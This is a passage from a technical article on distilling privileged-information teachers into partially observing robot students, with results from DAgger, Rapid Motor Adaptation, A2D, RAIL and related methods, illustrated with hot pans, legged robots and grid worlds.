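In the pan example, the student sees the tool in use because the teacher needs it for hot pans. But the average can't include an action that the teacher never takes in any of the look-alike states. A teacher that knows the temperature never tests a pan before picking it up, so a student that copies it won't either.

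Weihs and colleagues built a small game, Poisoned Doors, around this problem. An agent faces N doors. The first has a combination lock, and opening it with the correct code earns 1 point. The code stays the same every round, so an agent can learn it. The other doors are unlocked. One of them, chosen at random each round, earns the agent 2 points, and each of the others loses it 2 points. An agent that doesn't know which door earns 2 points does best by entering the code and taking the single point.

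The teacher knows which door hides the prize and always opens it. The student therefore sees each unlocked door opened equally often and the locked door never. It learns to pick one of the N − 1 unlocked doors at random. One of these earns 2 and the other N − 2 cost 2 each, so its average score is

[2 − 2(N − 2)] / (N − 1) = −2(N − 3) / (N − 1)

With four doors, this comes to −0.67, compared with 1 for the safe door. With more doors it gets closer to −2, although the teacher still scores 2 every time.

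In the experiment, with four doors and a ten-digit code, cloning scored −0.60 and DAgger −0.59, close to the prediction. Reinforcement learning without a teacher scored 0, which is also the reward for a wrong code. Cloning followed by reinforcement learning scored −0.17, worse than having no teacher, because the student had learned to ignore the locked door and had to unlearn this before discovering the code by chance. The paper's method, ADVISOR, scored 1. It relies on reward where the student can't reproduce the teacher's action.

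The order of these results matters for safety because fine-tuning on reward after imitation is a natural way to repair a student. This fine-tuning may fail if acting cautiously requires a long sequence of steps that the student has learned never to begin.

### More data, a larger network or DAgger

The averaging result describes the student with the lowest possible loss, so more data only brings a real student closer to that result. With a hundred pans in the dataset, the student might grasp 86% or 94% of the time, depending on how many happened to be hot. With a million, it will grasp very close to 90% of the time.

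A larger network doesn't help either, because the proof already assumes a student that can represent any rule based on its observations. Weihs and colleagues tested this case in a grid world with a reward in one of the four corners. They encoded the observations so that even a very simple student could represent every possible rule. A student that copied a teacher with the same field of view did almost as well as possible. When the teacher could see even slightly further, the student did much worse, though the largest differences in view did not always give the worst results.

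DAgger changes which situations appear in the training data, and therefore the weights in the average. This can matter a good deal when the student's actions affect how often it meets a hazard. But if the pan was hot or cold before the robot arrived, the student's behaviour does not affect the odds, and the teacher's labels still split 90 to 10. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) proved that an algorithm closely related to DAgger still learns the teacher's average over the possible states, even with unlimited data.

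In one test by Mammadov and colleagues, DAgger did worse than cloning. The student controlled a simulated running robot but saw only the right half of each image, while the teacher received all the joint positions and speeds. The teacher scored 2,187, the cloned student −268 and the DAgger student −484. When the students saw the whole image, cloning scored 2,113 and DAgger 2,100, so missing information was again the main obstacle.

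Reinforcement learning from the same half-images, without a teacher, scored 1,824, so half an image was still enough to run well. It also solved Corners and TunnelVision every time, while DAgger usually failed at both. It did slightly worse than DAgger only in CollectHealth, where its success rate was 0.78. In the other tasks, the students had enough information for a good policy, but that policy differed from the teacher's. A robot that can't see heat is in the same position, because always using the tool doesn't require a heat sensor.

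### A student with memory

If the student has memory, the formula still holds, with o standing for everything the student has observed so far. Two pans may look identical now, but if the student observed a difference between them earlier, it can treat them differently. If its earlier observations were identical too, the average is the same as before.

Weihs and colleagues show this with a student that remembers everything it has observed. The student starts in the middle of a corridor and can see only a short distance. The goal is equally likely to be at either end. The teacher is given the goal's location and walks straight to it. Until an end of the corridor comes into view, the student's memory contains no information about where the goal is, so it steps left or right at random. In a corridor with ten cells on each side of the start and a view of one cell, it needs 91 steps on average,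 compared with 19 for picking a direction and turning back only if the goal isn't there.

Song and colleagues studied how much a longer memory helps the student when each image is usually, but not always, enough to identify the state. If the robot's actions have predictable effects, the student can combine the remembered images and get closer to the teacher. If the state changes at random, old images soon stop being useful. They constructed a case in which no length of memory closes the gap between student and teacher. In simulated walking with random motor noise, students trained with DAgger did no better with longer memories, while reinforcement learning sometimes did.

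Memory can also cause a cloned student to make mistakes. During training, its record of the past contains the teacher's actions, which depend on information the student lacks. If the teacher has just reached for the tool, the pan must be hot, so the student learns to continue whatever it was just doing. On the real robot, the record contains the student's own actions. The student may reach for the pan with bare fingers, which it does 90% of the time regardless of temperature, and then continue as if that choice showed the pan was cold. Song and colleagues mention this effect, called latching, as a reason cloning and DAgger can produce different students. With DAgger, the teacher labels situations that the student's own choices led to, so the student can learn that having reached for a pan is no evidence that the pan is cold.

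## When a student can infer a hidden hazard from what it has seen

A robot cannot see how slippery an oily floor is, but once it steps on the oil, its feet slide further than its motor commands should move them. Information missing from any single camera image may be in the history of what the robot has seen, felt and done. If it is, a student with memory can avoid most of the averaging problem. This is the strongest case for distillation, and it explains much of the method's success with legged robots.

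Sometimes the student only has to remember an earlier image. In *Keeping Jerk in Check* (2026), a depth camera shows only the ground ahead, so the student needs earlier frames to know what is under the robot now. Mosbach and Behnke gave their grasping student the recent sequence of detections because clutter often hid the requested object. Friction and weight never appear in an image, so the robot has to infer them from how its body responds.

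### Friction and load

An influential version of this idea is Rapid Motor Adaptation, which Kumar, Fu and colleagues introduced in *RMA* (2021) for a four-legged robot without a camera. It works as follows:

1. In simulation, a policy learns to walk by reinforcement learning. It receives 17 privileged numbers, which cover the weight and position of the load, the strength of each motor, the friction and the height of the ground. A small network compresses them into eight numbers before they reach the policy.
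2. A second network, the adaptation module, learns to predict those eight numbers from the last half second of joint readings and actions. This is possible because the same command moves a leg differently on oil than on carpet, or under a heavy load.
3. The module trains on runs in which the policy acts on the module's own predictions, so it also learns from the stumbles that its mistakes cause. This is the same idea as in DAgger.
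4. On the real robot, the module's predictions replace the privileged numbers.

In simulated tests with changing friction, load and motor strength, the robot succeeded 73.5% of the time when its adaptation module estimated these conditions from half a second of history. It did only slightly better, 76.2%, when given the true values. Without the module, the same policy succeeded 52.1% of the time. A policy trained to handle all the conditions without estimating them succeeded 62.4% of the time, and Kumar and colleagues describe it as very conservative. The real robot crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90% of its attempts.

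The adaptation module copies the teacher's summary of the situation instead of its actions, but it still has the averaging problem. It trains on squared error, so it outputs an average when the history contains no clue. Suppose one pan in ten is at 200 °C and the rest are at 20 °C. A module that had to estimate the temperature from uninformative images would output 38 °C. No pan is at that temperature, and a policy that received this estimate would grasp even a hot pan with bare fingers.

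More recent systems estimate physical quantities directly. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Proprioceptive Force Estimation for Quadruped Locomotion and Human-Robot Interaction*, trained a robot dog to estimate the force on its body from 0.18 seconds of joint and motion readings. In simulation, the estimate's typical error was between 1.4 and 2.8 newtons, roughly the weight of 150 to 300 grams. Under sustained forces, the robot stayed up in 94.6% of tests, compared with 68.3% for a policy that used only current readings.

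An estimate like this can also make a robot safer around obstacles. Zhong (2025), in *Bridging Adaptivity and Safety*, fed estimates of friction and load into the part of a legged robot's controller that decides when to switch from fast running to a collision-avoidance manoeuvre. On real floors of unknown slipperiness, with loads of up to 8 kg, the robot's collision rate was 2.36 times lower than with an earlier system that lacked such estimates. The robot was also 19.8% faster, so the lower collision rate was not simply a result of slowing down.

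### Remembering a wall after touching it

A robot can sense friction at every step, but it can sense a wall only while touching it. Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Contact-Consistent Learning of Persistent Route Memory for Blind Legged Navigation*, tested whether a robot dog with no camera could remember a wall after leaving it. The robot walks into a blocked corridor, hits the wall, backs out and returns to a junction. By then its joint and motor readings are the same whichever corridor was blocked, so it needs memory to know which way to go.

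The teacher's map in this experiment shows only the wall segments the robot has already touched and the ground it has covered. A network compresses the map into 32 numbers. The student learns to reproduce those numbers from its history of joint positions, motor torques and accelerations, and then learns to steer with them. In simulated mazes with a longer detour, the student escaped the dead end 95% of the time, compared with 57% for a network with the same memory capacity that learned only to match the teacher's actions. On a real robot, the rates were 87% and 33%, over 30 trials each.

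Feng and colleagues also edited the memory. When they erased the 32 numbers at the junction, the robot chose the right corridor 49% of the time, no better than chance. When they inserted the numbers from a run in which the other corridor had been blocked, the robot walked into the wall. These results are good evidence that the student used what it had learned from the collision.

A new teacher given the complete map succeeded on every layout, but its student chose the open corridor 81% of the time, compared with 100% for the student of the teacher with the partial map. The teacher with the complete map was reacting to walls that its student had never touched, so the student again had to average over situations it could not tell apart.

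The memory also fades. With 20 seconds between the collision and the decision, the robot chose correctly 70% of the time, and at 30 seconds it did no better than chance. A kitchen robot that saw a pan on a lit burner a minute ago would need a longer memory than that, and the half second of history in Rapid Motor Adaptation would not include the sighting.

### When the first contact is the injury

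*PROBE* (Ramesh, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) shows that a robot dog can learn about boxes it cannot see by bumping into them. The robot uses its joint torques and its own motion to estimate the boxes' position and size, and whether they can move. By pushing one box, it can even detect a second box hidden behind the first. But the robot learns about a box only when it touches that box or pushes something else into it, and even the successful robot collided with something 24 times per trial on average.

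Finding an obstacle by running into it is acceptable for a cardboard box, but not for a person or a flame. Memory of a collision might keep the robot from hitting the same person again, but a safety policy is supposed to prevent the first collision.

Friction and weight are easier to infer because a robot can usually sense them before they cause a failure. It can feel a foot slide a little before falling, and it can feel the weight of a full bottle before lifting it off the table. But these signals can come too late. Kumar and colleagues' robot detected the oil only after it had started to slip. They also say that sudden drops on stairs sometimes made it fall, which is one reason they recommend adding a camera.

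Touch also gives a robot little information about what it has touched. Wang and colleagues' robot uses the same force estimate to carry a load and to follow a person pulling it on a leash, and the estimator does not distinguish between the two. Feng and colleagues had to leave random pushes out of training because a robot without a camera cannot tell a push from hitting a wall. A robot arm that meets resistance while closing a drawer may have the same problem, since a jammed runner and somebody's fingers can produce similar forces at first.

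### How much the history leaves open

Song and colleagues provide a way to measure how much a student still doesn't know after taking its whole history into account. They call it the decodability error. At each step, take the student's belief, find the probability of the likeliest state and subtract it from one. Then average the result over all the histories that the policy meets:

εₕ = E[1 − maxₛ bₕ(s)]

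Here bₕ(s) is the belief that the state at step h is s. The error is zero if the history always identifies the state.

If a pan is hot one time in ten and looks the same either way, the most likely state is "cold", with probability 0.9, so the decodability error is 0.1. A clue can reduce the error without removing it. In the earlier steam example, one pan in five was hot, so the error before looking for steam was 0.2. After looking, it is 0.29 in the 14% of cases with steam and about 0.12 in the rest, which averages to 0.14.

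A person who has just walked out of view is harder to locate. Divide the floor into squares half a metre wide, and suppose that the person can walk at 1.4 metres per second and is equally likely to be in any square within reach. After half a second there are about six such squares, so the error is about 0.84. After two seconds there are nearly a hundred, and it is 0.99. (People tend to keep going in the same direction, so the real errors would be smaller.)

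Most of that uncertainty may not affect the teacher's actions. Suppose the teacher brakes only if the person is in the 2.5 square metres the robot is about to cross, out of about 25 where the person could be. It then drives on in 90% of the possible cases. For situations like this, Song and colleagues define a second measure, the action-prediction error, which is one minus the probability of the teacher's most likely action given the history. Here it is 0.1, the same as for the pan.

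### A limit on what distillation can lose

Song and colleagues use the decodability error to limit how far a student can fall below its teacher. Scale the rewards so that the total for a run always lies between 0 and 1, and suppose the student averages the teacher's actions using the correct belief. Then

teacher's average score − student's average score ≤ 2 × (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_H)

where H is the number of steps. In words, the student's loss is at most twice the decodability error, added up over the run. If the student's belief is itself wrong, for example because its memory is too short, the bound has a second term for the difference between its belief and the correct one. The action-prediction error can take the place of ε in the formula.

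Copying the average has the same effect as drawing a state at random from the belief and taking the teacher's action for that state. The true state also follows the belief, so the chance that the two states differ is 1 − Σ b(s)². This is at most twice the chance that the most likely state is wrong, which gives the factor of two. For the pan, this chance is 1 − 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.18, just under the limit of 0.20.

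The same limit applies to the probability of any event, including harm. If the teacher never touches a hot pan, the student can do so in at most 20% of trials, and the true figure from the earlier calculation was 9%. But the limit quickly becomes useless over a long task. If a person stays out of view for 50 steps and the error is 0.1 at each, the summed limit is 10, and a probability can't exceed 1 anyway.

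### Why random changes hurt the student

Old observations lose their value when the state changes at random. In Song and colleagues' model, an observation identifies the state except with a small probability δ, when it may show anything. This is roughly like a camera whose view is occasionally blocked.

Suppose a floor is equally likely to be slippery or dry, and each sensor reading is wrong 10% of the time. After one reading the decodability error is 0.1. If the floor stays the same, three readings reduce it to 0.028 and five to 0.009. If the floor instead changed at random before every reading, the error would stay at 0.1.

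Slides from a seminar talk by Song and colleagues use an example of the second kind. The state is redrawn at every step, and the teacher's action always matches it. A student trained on reward learns to follow the sensor every time, so with δ = 0.1 it is wrong 10% of the time. A student that copies the teacher learns to go against the sensor 10% of the time, because the teacher's action disagreed with the reading that often, and so it is wrong 18% of the time. No student, however it is trained, can match the teacher on every one of 20 steps more than 12% of the time.

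Song and colleagues prove that when the state changes predictably, the student's loss has two parts. The first is proportional to δ and does not grow with the length of the task, and the second shrinks with every extra frame the student remembers. With δ = 0.01, each extra frame cuts the second part to about 28% of its previous size.

### Distillation against reinforcement learning

Song and colleagues tested these predictions on three simulated bodies: a running biped, a walking dog and a walking humanoid. The teachers received the exact state. The students received a stack of the last three camera images, from which they could infer motion. A third group used reinforcement learning on the same images, without a teacher.

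With no added randomness, DAgger gave the best final performance on all three tasks and reached it faster than reinforcement learning, which trained for 50,000 runs. Behaviour cloning on 2,000 recorded teacher runs was competitive for the walker but fell behind for the dog and the humanoid. When Song and colleagues varied the task length from 50 to 450 steps, the cloned students' losses grew clearly with length, and the DAgger students' losses grew less.

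They then made the motors unreliable by adding random noise to every command, with a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1. Reinforcement learning now outperformed DAgger, and its lead generally grew as the noise increased. Stacking up to four frames did not help DAgger catch up.

| | Motor noise | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Walker, dog, humanoid | None | DAgger best, and faster to train |
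| Dog, humanoid | 0.1 to 0.3 | Reinforcement learning ahead at the higher levels |

To find out what the students were missing, Song and colleagues trained separate networks to reconstruct the state from one to five images. The error was 0.82 for the speed of the humanoid's left ankle and 0.006 for the angle of its left elbow, on a scale where always guessing the average gives an error of 1. Images showed where the limbs were but not how fast they were turning. The errors were also largest at the start of a run, when there was little history to draw on. A household robot that has just entered a room has similarly little history to use.

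### Copying a teacher with shaky hands

The best teacher to copy may be one that trained with noisier motors than the student will have. Song and colleagues trained teachers at noise levels from 0.1 to 0.5, then had students copy each one in an environment with noise of 0.2. The teacher trained at 0.2 was best adapted to that environment but did not produce the best student. Some teachers trained with more noise had actions that were easier to predict from images, and their students earned more reward. The improvement was substantial for the humanoid and modest for the dog.

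Suppose a robot has to reach between two glasses 10 cm apart. A teacher with perfectly steady motors can pass anywhere in the gap, so it may keep left in one scene and right in another that looks almost the same. If its arm shakes, the middle is the safest path in both scenes, and the student can copy the action without telling them apart. Song and colleagues offer a similar argument as a possible explanation, without claiming that it always holds. Too much noise can undo the benefit, because there may be no safe path left and the teacher's choices may vary again. In a world with no motor noise, the students did best with a teacher trained without noise.

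This method is attractive for a visible hazard because it gives the teacher a reason to keep its distance without anyone having to choose a safety margin. For a hidden hazard, it has the same weakness as a wider margin. A shaky teacher would still pick up cold pans with bare fingers, because an unsteady grip on a cold pan doesn't cause burns.

### How a small error can hide a severe harm

Song and colleagues' experiments are about locomotion, where a wrong guess usually causes only a stumble and the next few images provide more information. A steel pan's temperature should suit distillation because it changes slowly and predictably, but only if at least one image contains some trace of it. Without one, even a thousand identical frames leave the decodability error at 0.1. Memory works only if the hazard leaves some evidence in the history and then stays much the same until the robot acts on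 it. Friction usually meets both conditions, but a person who was seen walking behind a wall may soon have moved.

The bound also gives little weight to severity, because it first scales all rewards to lie between 0 and 1. In the earlier pan example, the penalty for a burn was 20 points and the best outcome earned 1, so a limit of 0.2 on the scaled loss allows the student to lose 4.2 points per trial. If the penalty is 2,000 points, the same limit allows a loss of about 400 points.

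Rare hazards are harder still to detect in an average. If somebody is standing behind one door in a thousand, the decodability error at each door is only 0.001, the same as for a student that ignored the possibility altogether. A robot that went through 500 doors a day at full speed would meet somebody behind one about every two days.

Engineers can avoid this problem by measuring the student's mistakes separately in the trials where the hazard was present. In the pan example, the student's choice differs from its teacher's in 18% of all trials, but in 90% of those where the pan is hot.

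## Why an all-seeing teacher never checks, and how to fit a teacher to its student

When nothing a robot has seen so far reveals a hazard, the robot can sometimes go and find out. Suppose the kitchen robot can touch a pan with a temperature probe before it chooses between bare fingers and a tool. A student with only a camera badly needs this test, but its teacher will never demonstrate it, for these reasons:

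1. The test costs something. Say it takes time worth 0.1 points.
2. The only benefit of the test is information. The pan is exactly as hot afterwards as it was before.
3. The teacher already has that information, because the simulator supplies the temperature.

Testing therefore lowers the teacher's score, so reinforcement learning steers the teacher away from it. With the earlier figures (one pan in ten is hot, a bare grasp earns 1 on a cold pan and −20 on a hot one, and the tool always earns 0.6), the options compare like this:

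| | Robot that reads the temperature | Robot that cannot see it |
|---|---|---|
| Bare fingers on cold pans, tool on hot ones | 0.96 | Not possible |
| Test, then choose | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Always the tool | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Always bare fingers | −1.10 | −1.10 |

Testing first is the best option for a robot that cannot see the temperature, and it scores far better than the −0.93 that a student gets by copying the teacher. The teacher already sees the temperature, so it would lose 0.1 points by testing and gain nothing.

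Each of the three premises can fail. If a check carries no penalty, the teacher has no reason to avoid it or to do it. A check may also be part of the task, as when a robot has to open a cabinet to fetch a plate, and a student that copies this sees inside. The teacher may also lack the information, like the robot dog's teacher, whose map showed only the walls it had already touched. But all three premises hold when the teacher reads the exact state and the probe only measures.

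With DAgger, if the student happens to test a pan during training, the teacher's next label agrees with the reading, so the student can learn how to act on readings. But the teacher labeled the previous step "grasp" or "tool", never "test", so the student also learns not to take readings. Engineers who know which test they want can script it at the start of every run and let the student copy the rest. It is harder to get a student to learn a useful check that nobody has specified.

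### What a test is worth

Arora, Choudhury and Scherer (2018), in *Hindsight is Only 50/50*, define the expected value of information as the average score a robot can expect after an observation, minus the score it could expect before. They prove that this value is never negative, because the robot can always ignore the observation and act as it would have without it.

A robot that is told the pan's temperature averages 0.96, compared with 0.6 at best without that information. Knowing the temperature therefore adds 0.36, so a test that lowers the average by 0.1 still leaves a net gain of 0.26. The teacher would gain nothing from the test because it already sees the temperature.

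The value of knowing whether a pan is hot depends on how likely it is to be hot. If nearly every pan is hot, the robot should just use the tool, and if almost none are, it should just use its fingers. With these figures, a test with a penalty of 0.1 points is worthwhile when the probability of a hot pan is between about 0.5% and 75%. The value also depends on how bad a burn is. When one pan in a thousand is hot and the penalty for a burn is 20 points, the information is worth only 0.02 points, so the robot shouldn't test. If the penalty is 2,000 points, the information is worth 0.40 points and the robot should test every pan, but copying the teacher produces the same student in both cases.

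### Planning as if the uncertainty were about to end

A planning method called QMDP has a related flaw. Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, introduced it as a cheap way to act on a belief. It picks the action with the highest value of

Σₛ b(s) × Q(s, a)

where b(s) is the belief in state s, and Q(s, a) is what a robot with full knowledge would earn by taking action a now and acting perfectly from then on. This averages outcomes, not the teacher's choices, so severity counts: a bare grasp scores −1.1 and the tool 0.6.

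The test scores −0.1 + 0.96 = 0.86, so QMDP would choose it if standing still were not an option, but for the wrong reason. The formula assumes that the robot will know the full state from the next step on, whatever it does now, so a broken probe that shows random numbers would score the same as a working one. Standing still for one step, with a penalty of 0.05, scores 0.91 and beats the test. At the next step the robot knows no more than before, so the calculation comes out the same and the robot stands still again.

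Arora and colleagues go further and argue that planners of this kind never gather information. In their first example, a tiger is behind one of two doors. Opening the other door earns 100 points, opening the tiger's door earns nothing, and listening loses 1 point but reveals where the tiger is. But by the formula they give, listening scores 99 and opening either door scores 50, so the planner would listen.

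Their second example fits their argument better. A drone starts in the middle of a three-by-three grid and earns 100 points for reaching the cell with a car in it. It loses 1 point for moving to another cell and 2 for climbing to look at the whole grid. If the car is equally likely to be in any of the other eight cells, QMDP assigns a value of 98 to moving next door and 97.5 to climbing, so the drone moves without looking first. The example also limits how many points the drone can lose in a run, so a drone that searches cell by cell can reach at most six of the eight cells before the run ends.

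### The frozen lake

*Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs* (Warrington, Lavington and colleagues, 2021) presents two small grid worlds in which a student (the "trainee") that copies its teacher (the "expert") fails badly. An agent loses 2 points for each move and 100 for hitting the hazard, and gains 20 for reaching the goal.

In Frozen Lake, the hazard is a patch of weak ice somewhere in the nine squares at the centre. The expert's input includes the patch's position, so the expert crosses the lake and steers around the patch. The trainee's image doesn't show the patch, so the trainee should walk around the whole lake. In Tiger Door, the trainee can't see where the goal and the hazard are until it makes a detour to press a button, which the expert doesn't need because its input already includes both positions.

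| | Expert | Trainee that copies the expert | Best possible with the trainee's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | 10.66 | −26.6 | 4 |
| Tiger Door | 6 | −54 | 2 |

In Frozen Lake, the trainee can avoid the hazard without the missing information by taking a detour, while in Tiger Door it has to check first to get that information. In both games, a trainee that learns by imitation goes straight toward the danger instead.

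### Training the expert on the trainee's reward

Warrington and colleagues' remedy, adaptive asymmetric DAgger or A2D, keeps changing the expert during training. It repeats three steps:

1. The trainee performs the task, at first with the expert taking some of the actions.
2. Reinforcement learning updates the expert, using the reward that the trainee can expect.
3. The trainee copies the updated expert.

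In the second step, the expert shifts its action probabilities so as to maximise

E[Σₐ expert(a | s) × Q(b, a)]

Under A2D, the expert still receives the full state s, but its actions are scored by Q(b, a), the reward the trainee can expect after action a given only the trainee's belief b. An ordinary expert would score a bare grasp of a cold pan at 1 point. Under A2D the grasp scores −1.1, the average over all the pans that look the same to the trainee. Using the tool scores 0.6, and testing the pan scores 0.86 once the trainee has learned to act on the reading. The expert therefore starts to test cold pans, even though it receives their temperature as input, and the trainee can copy that behavior.

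Warrington and colleagues prove that with exact updates and sufficiently flexible networks, this process ends at the best policy available to the trainee. In both grid worlds, A2D reached the best possible score, so it produced the detour and the check. It needed about as many simulated steps as training an expert on the full state, while reinforcement learning directly on the images did not reach that score in the same number of steps. In a driving simulator, A2D also avoided hitting a child who might run out from behind a parked truck, which plain imitation often failed to do.

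### When the expert can still cheat

A2D depends on a good estimate of Q(b, a), and the estimate that takes the least compute is the reward from a single run. But that reward depends on the true state. If the pan in this run was cold, the bare grasp earned 1 point, not −1.1, and the expert again learns that cold pans are safe to grasp.

Warrington and colleagues found this failure in a version of Tiger Door in which the expert can reach the goal in one move. With single-run estimates, the expert learned to earn 18 points, but its trainee averaged −42. When they trained a separate network to estimate Q(b, a) across many runs, the trainee learned the right behaviour. Moving the goal one or two squares further away also fixed the problem, because the estimate then relied less on the outcome of a single step.

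Warrington and colleagues regard the one-move version as an unusual corner case and recommend the estimate that needs less computation by default. The case may be less unusual for physical hazards. A burn immediately follows the grasp, and a shock immediately follows contact with a live wire, so the reward for that one step reveals the hidden fact. They could not find a general rule for when the separate network is necessary, but they suggest training one if the expert keeps outscoring the trainee or the two keep acting differently.

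### Penalizing what the student cannot predict

Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, also train teacher and student together, but they change the teacher's reward instead of replacing it with the student's. At each step the teacher receives

reward − λ × KL(teacher's action probabilities, student's action probabilities)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the averaging proof, and λ here weights disagreement, not harm. Because the penalty counts toward future reward, the teacher learns to avoid situations where the student cannot follow it. A second term in the training loss pulls the teacher's actions directly toward the student's. To avoid rendering images at every step, a third network learns to predict the student's actions from the teacher's input.

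The first test was a maze with a safe path through lava. Only the teacher could tell the path from the lava. An ordinary teacher walked through the maze, and its students failed. With the penalty, the teacher walked around the outside, and the student reached the goal in every test run.

In the second test, a drone had to fly past pillars using a forward-facing camera. Ordinary teachers succeeded in over 98% of runs without aiming the camera. With the penalty, the average angle between the camera and the direction of flight fell from 63 to 32 degrees. The penalized teacher learned to turn the camera and check for pillars because the student could predict the teacher's swerves only if it could see the pillars. In the third test, a robot arm had to open a drawer, and the penalized teacher learned to reach for the handle without blocking the camera's view of it.

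| Student's success rate | Cloning | DAgger | Joint training, no penalty | Joint training, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 5% | 8% | 38% | 46% |
| Drawer | 16% | 34% | 61% | 88% |

In the joint method, the teacher and student share the final layers of their networks, which convert an internal summary into an action. This sharing alone raised the drone's success to 38%, which accounts for most of its improvement over DAgger. The further 8 points from fitting the teacher to the student are within the variation between the three training runs, so the drawer result is stronger evidence for fitting.

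The penalty can also lead the teacher to test in the pan example. A teacher that chooses by temperature earns 0.96, but its average disagreement with the best possible student is 0.325, the lowest imitation loss from the earlier table. A teacher that tests every pan earns 0.86 with no disagreement, because the test gives the student the temperature too. Testing scores higher when 0.325λ exceeds 0.1, or λ is above about 0.31. If no probe is available, λ has to exceed about 1.1 before the teacher uses the tool on every pan.

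But as in plain imitation, severity has no effect on the teacher's choice, so the threshold for λ is the same whether the penalty for a burn is 20 points or 2,000. Rarer hazards raise the threshold. If one pan in a thousand is hot, the average disagreement is only 0.008, and λ must be above 12 before the teacher will test. With a smaller weight, the teacher keeps choosing by temperature, and the student grasps almost every hot pan it meets.

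### Hiding the temperature from the teacher

Engineers can prevent the problem by withholding the information from the teacher. *Racing the Clock* (2026) does this by hand, hiding the contents of unexplored rooms from its expert. This approach requires engineers to know in advance what the student will be able to work out. In *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning*, Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026) proposed a method for learning this automatically, which they later developed into RAIL.

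One network, called an encoder, turns the teacher's state into a list of numbers, or code, and a second encoder does the same for the student's image. The same policy can act on either code. It trains on the teacher's codes and uses the student's codes on the real robot.

The encoders learn by matching. Take a batch of moments from simulated runs, and let tᵢ and sᵢ be the teacher's and student's codes for moment i, each scaled to length one. The loss for that moment is

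−log [exp(k × tᵢ·sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(k × tᵢ·sⱼ)]

where the sum runs over every moment j in the batch and k is a learned scale. The loss is low when the teacher's code resembles the student's code for the same moment more than the codes for other moments. The pan's position helps with this matching because both sides have it. The temperature doesn't help, because nothing in the image corresponds to it. A second loss pulls each matching pair closer together, and a third keeps the policy's outputs from jumping whenever the encoders change.

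Keeping the reward from training the encoders is essential. When Mammadov and colleagues let the reward train them, the teacher still succeeded every time in Corners, the game with a goal in one of four corners, but the student's success rate fell to 28%. The reward had taught the encoder to pass on the goal's location. When the encoders were shielded from the reward, a separate network correctly identified the goal's location from the teacher's code 25.4% of the time, about the same as guessing, though it identified the robot's own position every time.

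| Student's result with | RAIL | Messikommer and colleagues' penalty | Reinforcement learning without a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corners | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| TunnelVision | 1.00 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| CollectHealth | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Running robot, half an image | 2,510 | 721 | 1,824 |

These students need to look before they act. In TunnelVision, where the student sees only what is in front of it, an ordinary teacher never turns. A RAIL teacher has to turn, because its code leaves out the cells the student cannot see and it loses points for running into them. In Corners, the robot has to visit the corners in turn. If it follows the edge of the grid in one direction, it doesn't need to remember which ones it has tried.

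The same mechanism should make a RAIL teacher test pans. Without access to the temperature, it would burn itself during training and be penalized in full, so the severity of burns would matter again. The teacher's input must also record whether the robot has already used the probe. Otherwise, its encoder cannot distinguish cases where the student has the temperature from cases where it doesn't. In TunnelVision, the teacher's input includes the direction the robot is facing, which serves the same purpose.

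RAIL does not guarantee that the student can reproduce everything the teacher does, and its results depend on details of the setup. The earlier version used separate encoders and scored 1.00 in its version of TunnelVision. When Mammadov and colleagues gave RAIL separate encoders instead of partly shared ones, its student scored 0.60.

### Changing when the teacher helps

Kim, Chin and colleagues (2025) leave the teacher unchanged in *Distilling Realizable Students from Unrealizable Teachers*. In their main task, an object is in one of three drawers. The teacher is given the object's location and opens the right drawer. The student keeps track only of which drawers it has opened. A student trained by behavior cloning tries one drawer and stops. A student trained with DAgger does even worse. While it is between the drawers, it receives labels pointing to all three, so it moves back and forth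 without opening any.

Their first method, CritiQ, needs fewer labels. A second network learns to distinguish the student's runs from the teacher's, and the student queries the teacher only in situations that the teacher's runs do not cover, such as standing in front of an open, empty drawer. The teacher then goes to the right drawer, and the student learns to move on to another. The student's loss is the usual imitation loss plus a term that favours runs the second network misclassifies as the teacher's.

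The second method, ReTRy, trains the student by reinforcement learning and starts each attempt from a situation the teacher has visited, so the student often begins close to success. The teacher then takes over from situations the student has reached, and the situations the teacher passes through become new starting points.

In simulation, CritiQ found the object in 78% of runs and ReTRy in nearly all of them. Over 12 trials each on a real robot, CritiQ found it 66% of the time and ReTRy 100%. Reinforcement learning without these starting points never found it. CritiQ is quicker to train. According to the project page for *Distilling Realizable Students from Unrealizable Teachers*, it was searching more than one drawer within 100 minutes, while ReTRy took about 400 minutes to do the same and 500 to search all three.

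CritiQ's search is less useful around hazards than these figures suggest. It works because the teacher opens drawers anyway and a wrong guess only wastes time, whereas a wrong guess about the pan causes a burn. CritiQ could teach a robot to let go of a hot pan and fetch a tool, but this teacher will never give "test" as a label.

A student trained with ReTRy can discover the test because it learns from its own reward. However, the early starting points, taken from the teacher's runs, could mislead it. The teacher's bare fingers only come close to cold pans, so a student that starts from these moments finds that grasping is always safe. The later starting points, taken from the student's own runs, should correct some of this. Engineers could avoid the problem entirely by redrawing the pan's temperature before each attempt, with hot pans as common as they are in reality.

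### Does a fitted teacher give up too much?

Kim and colleagues correctly object that changing the teacher makes it worse at the task, since it has to depart from its own best policy. But the teacher is used only in simulation. In Frozen Lake, fitting the teacher to its student lowers the teacher's score by 6.66 points and raises the student's by 30.6. In the pan example, the teacher loses 0.1 points and the student gains 1.79.

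The objection is stronger against the penalty method. On the running robot, Mammadov and colleagues found that the penalty cut the teacher's score from 2,187 to 963. Its student scored 721, less than half of what reinforcement learning achieved from the same images without a teacher. One likely reason is that the penalty measures disagreement with the current student, whether that disagreement comes from something the student can never see or something it hasn't learned yet. The teacher may therefore give up a good way of running because the student is still bad at it.

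RAIL's teacher scored 2,628 on the same task, more than the unrestricted one. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the unrestricted teacher needed a smaller step size to train stably. RAIL also keeps the speed advantage of training with a teacher, taking about four hours compared with seven for reinforcement learning from images.

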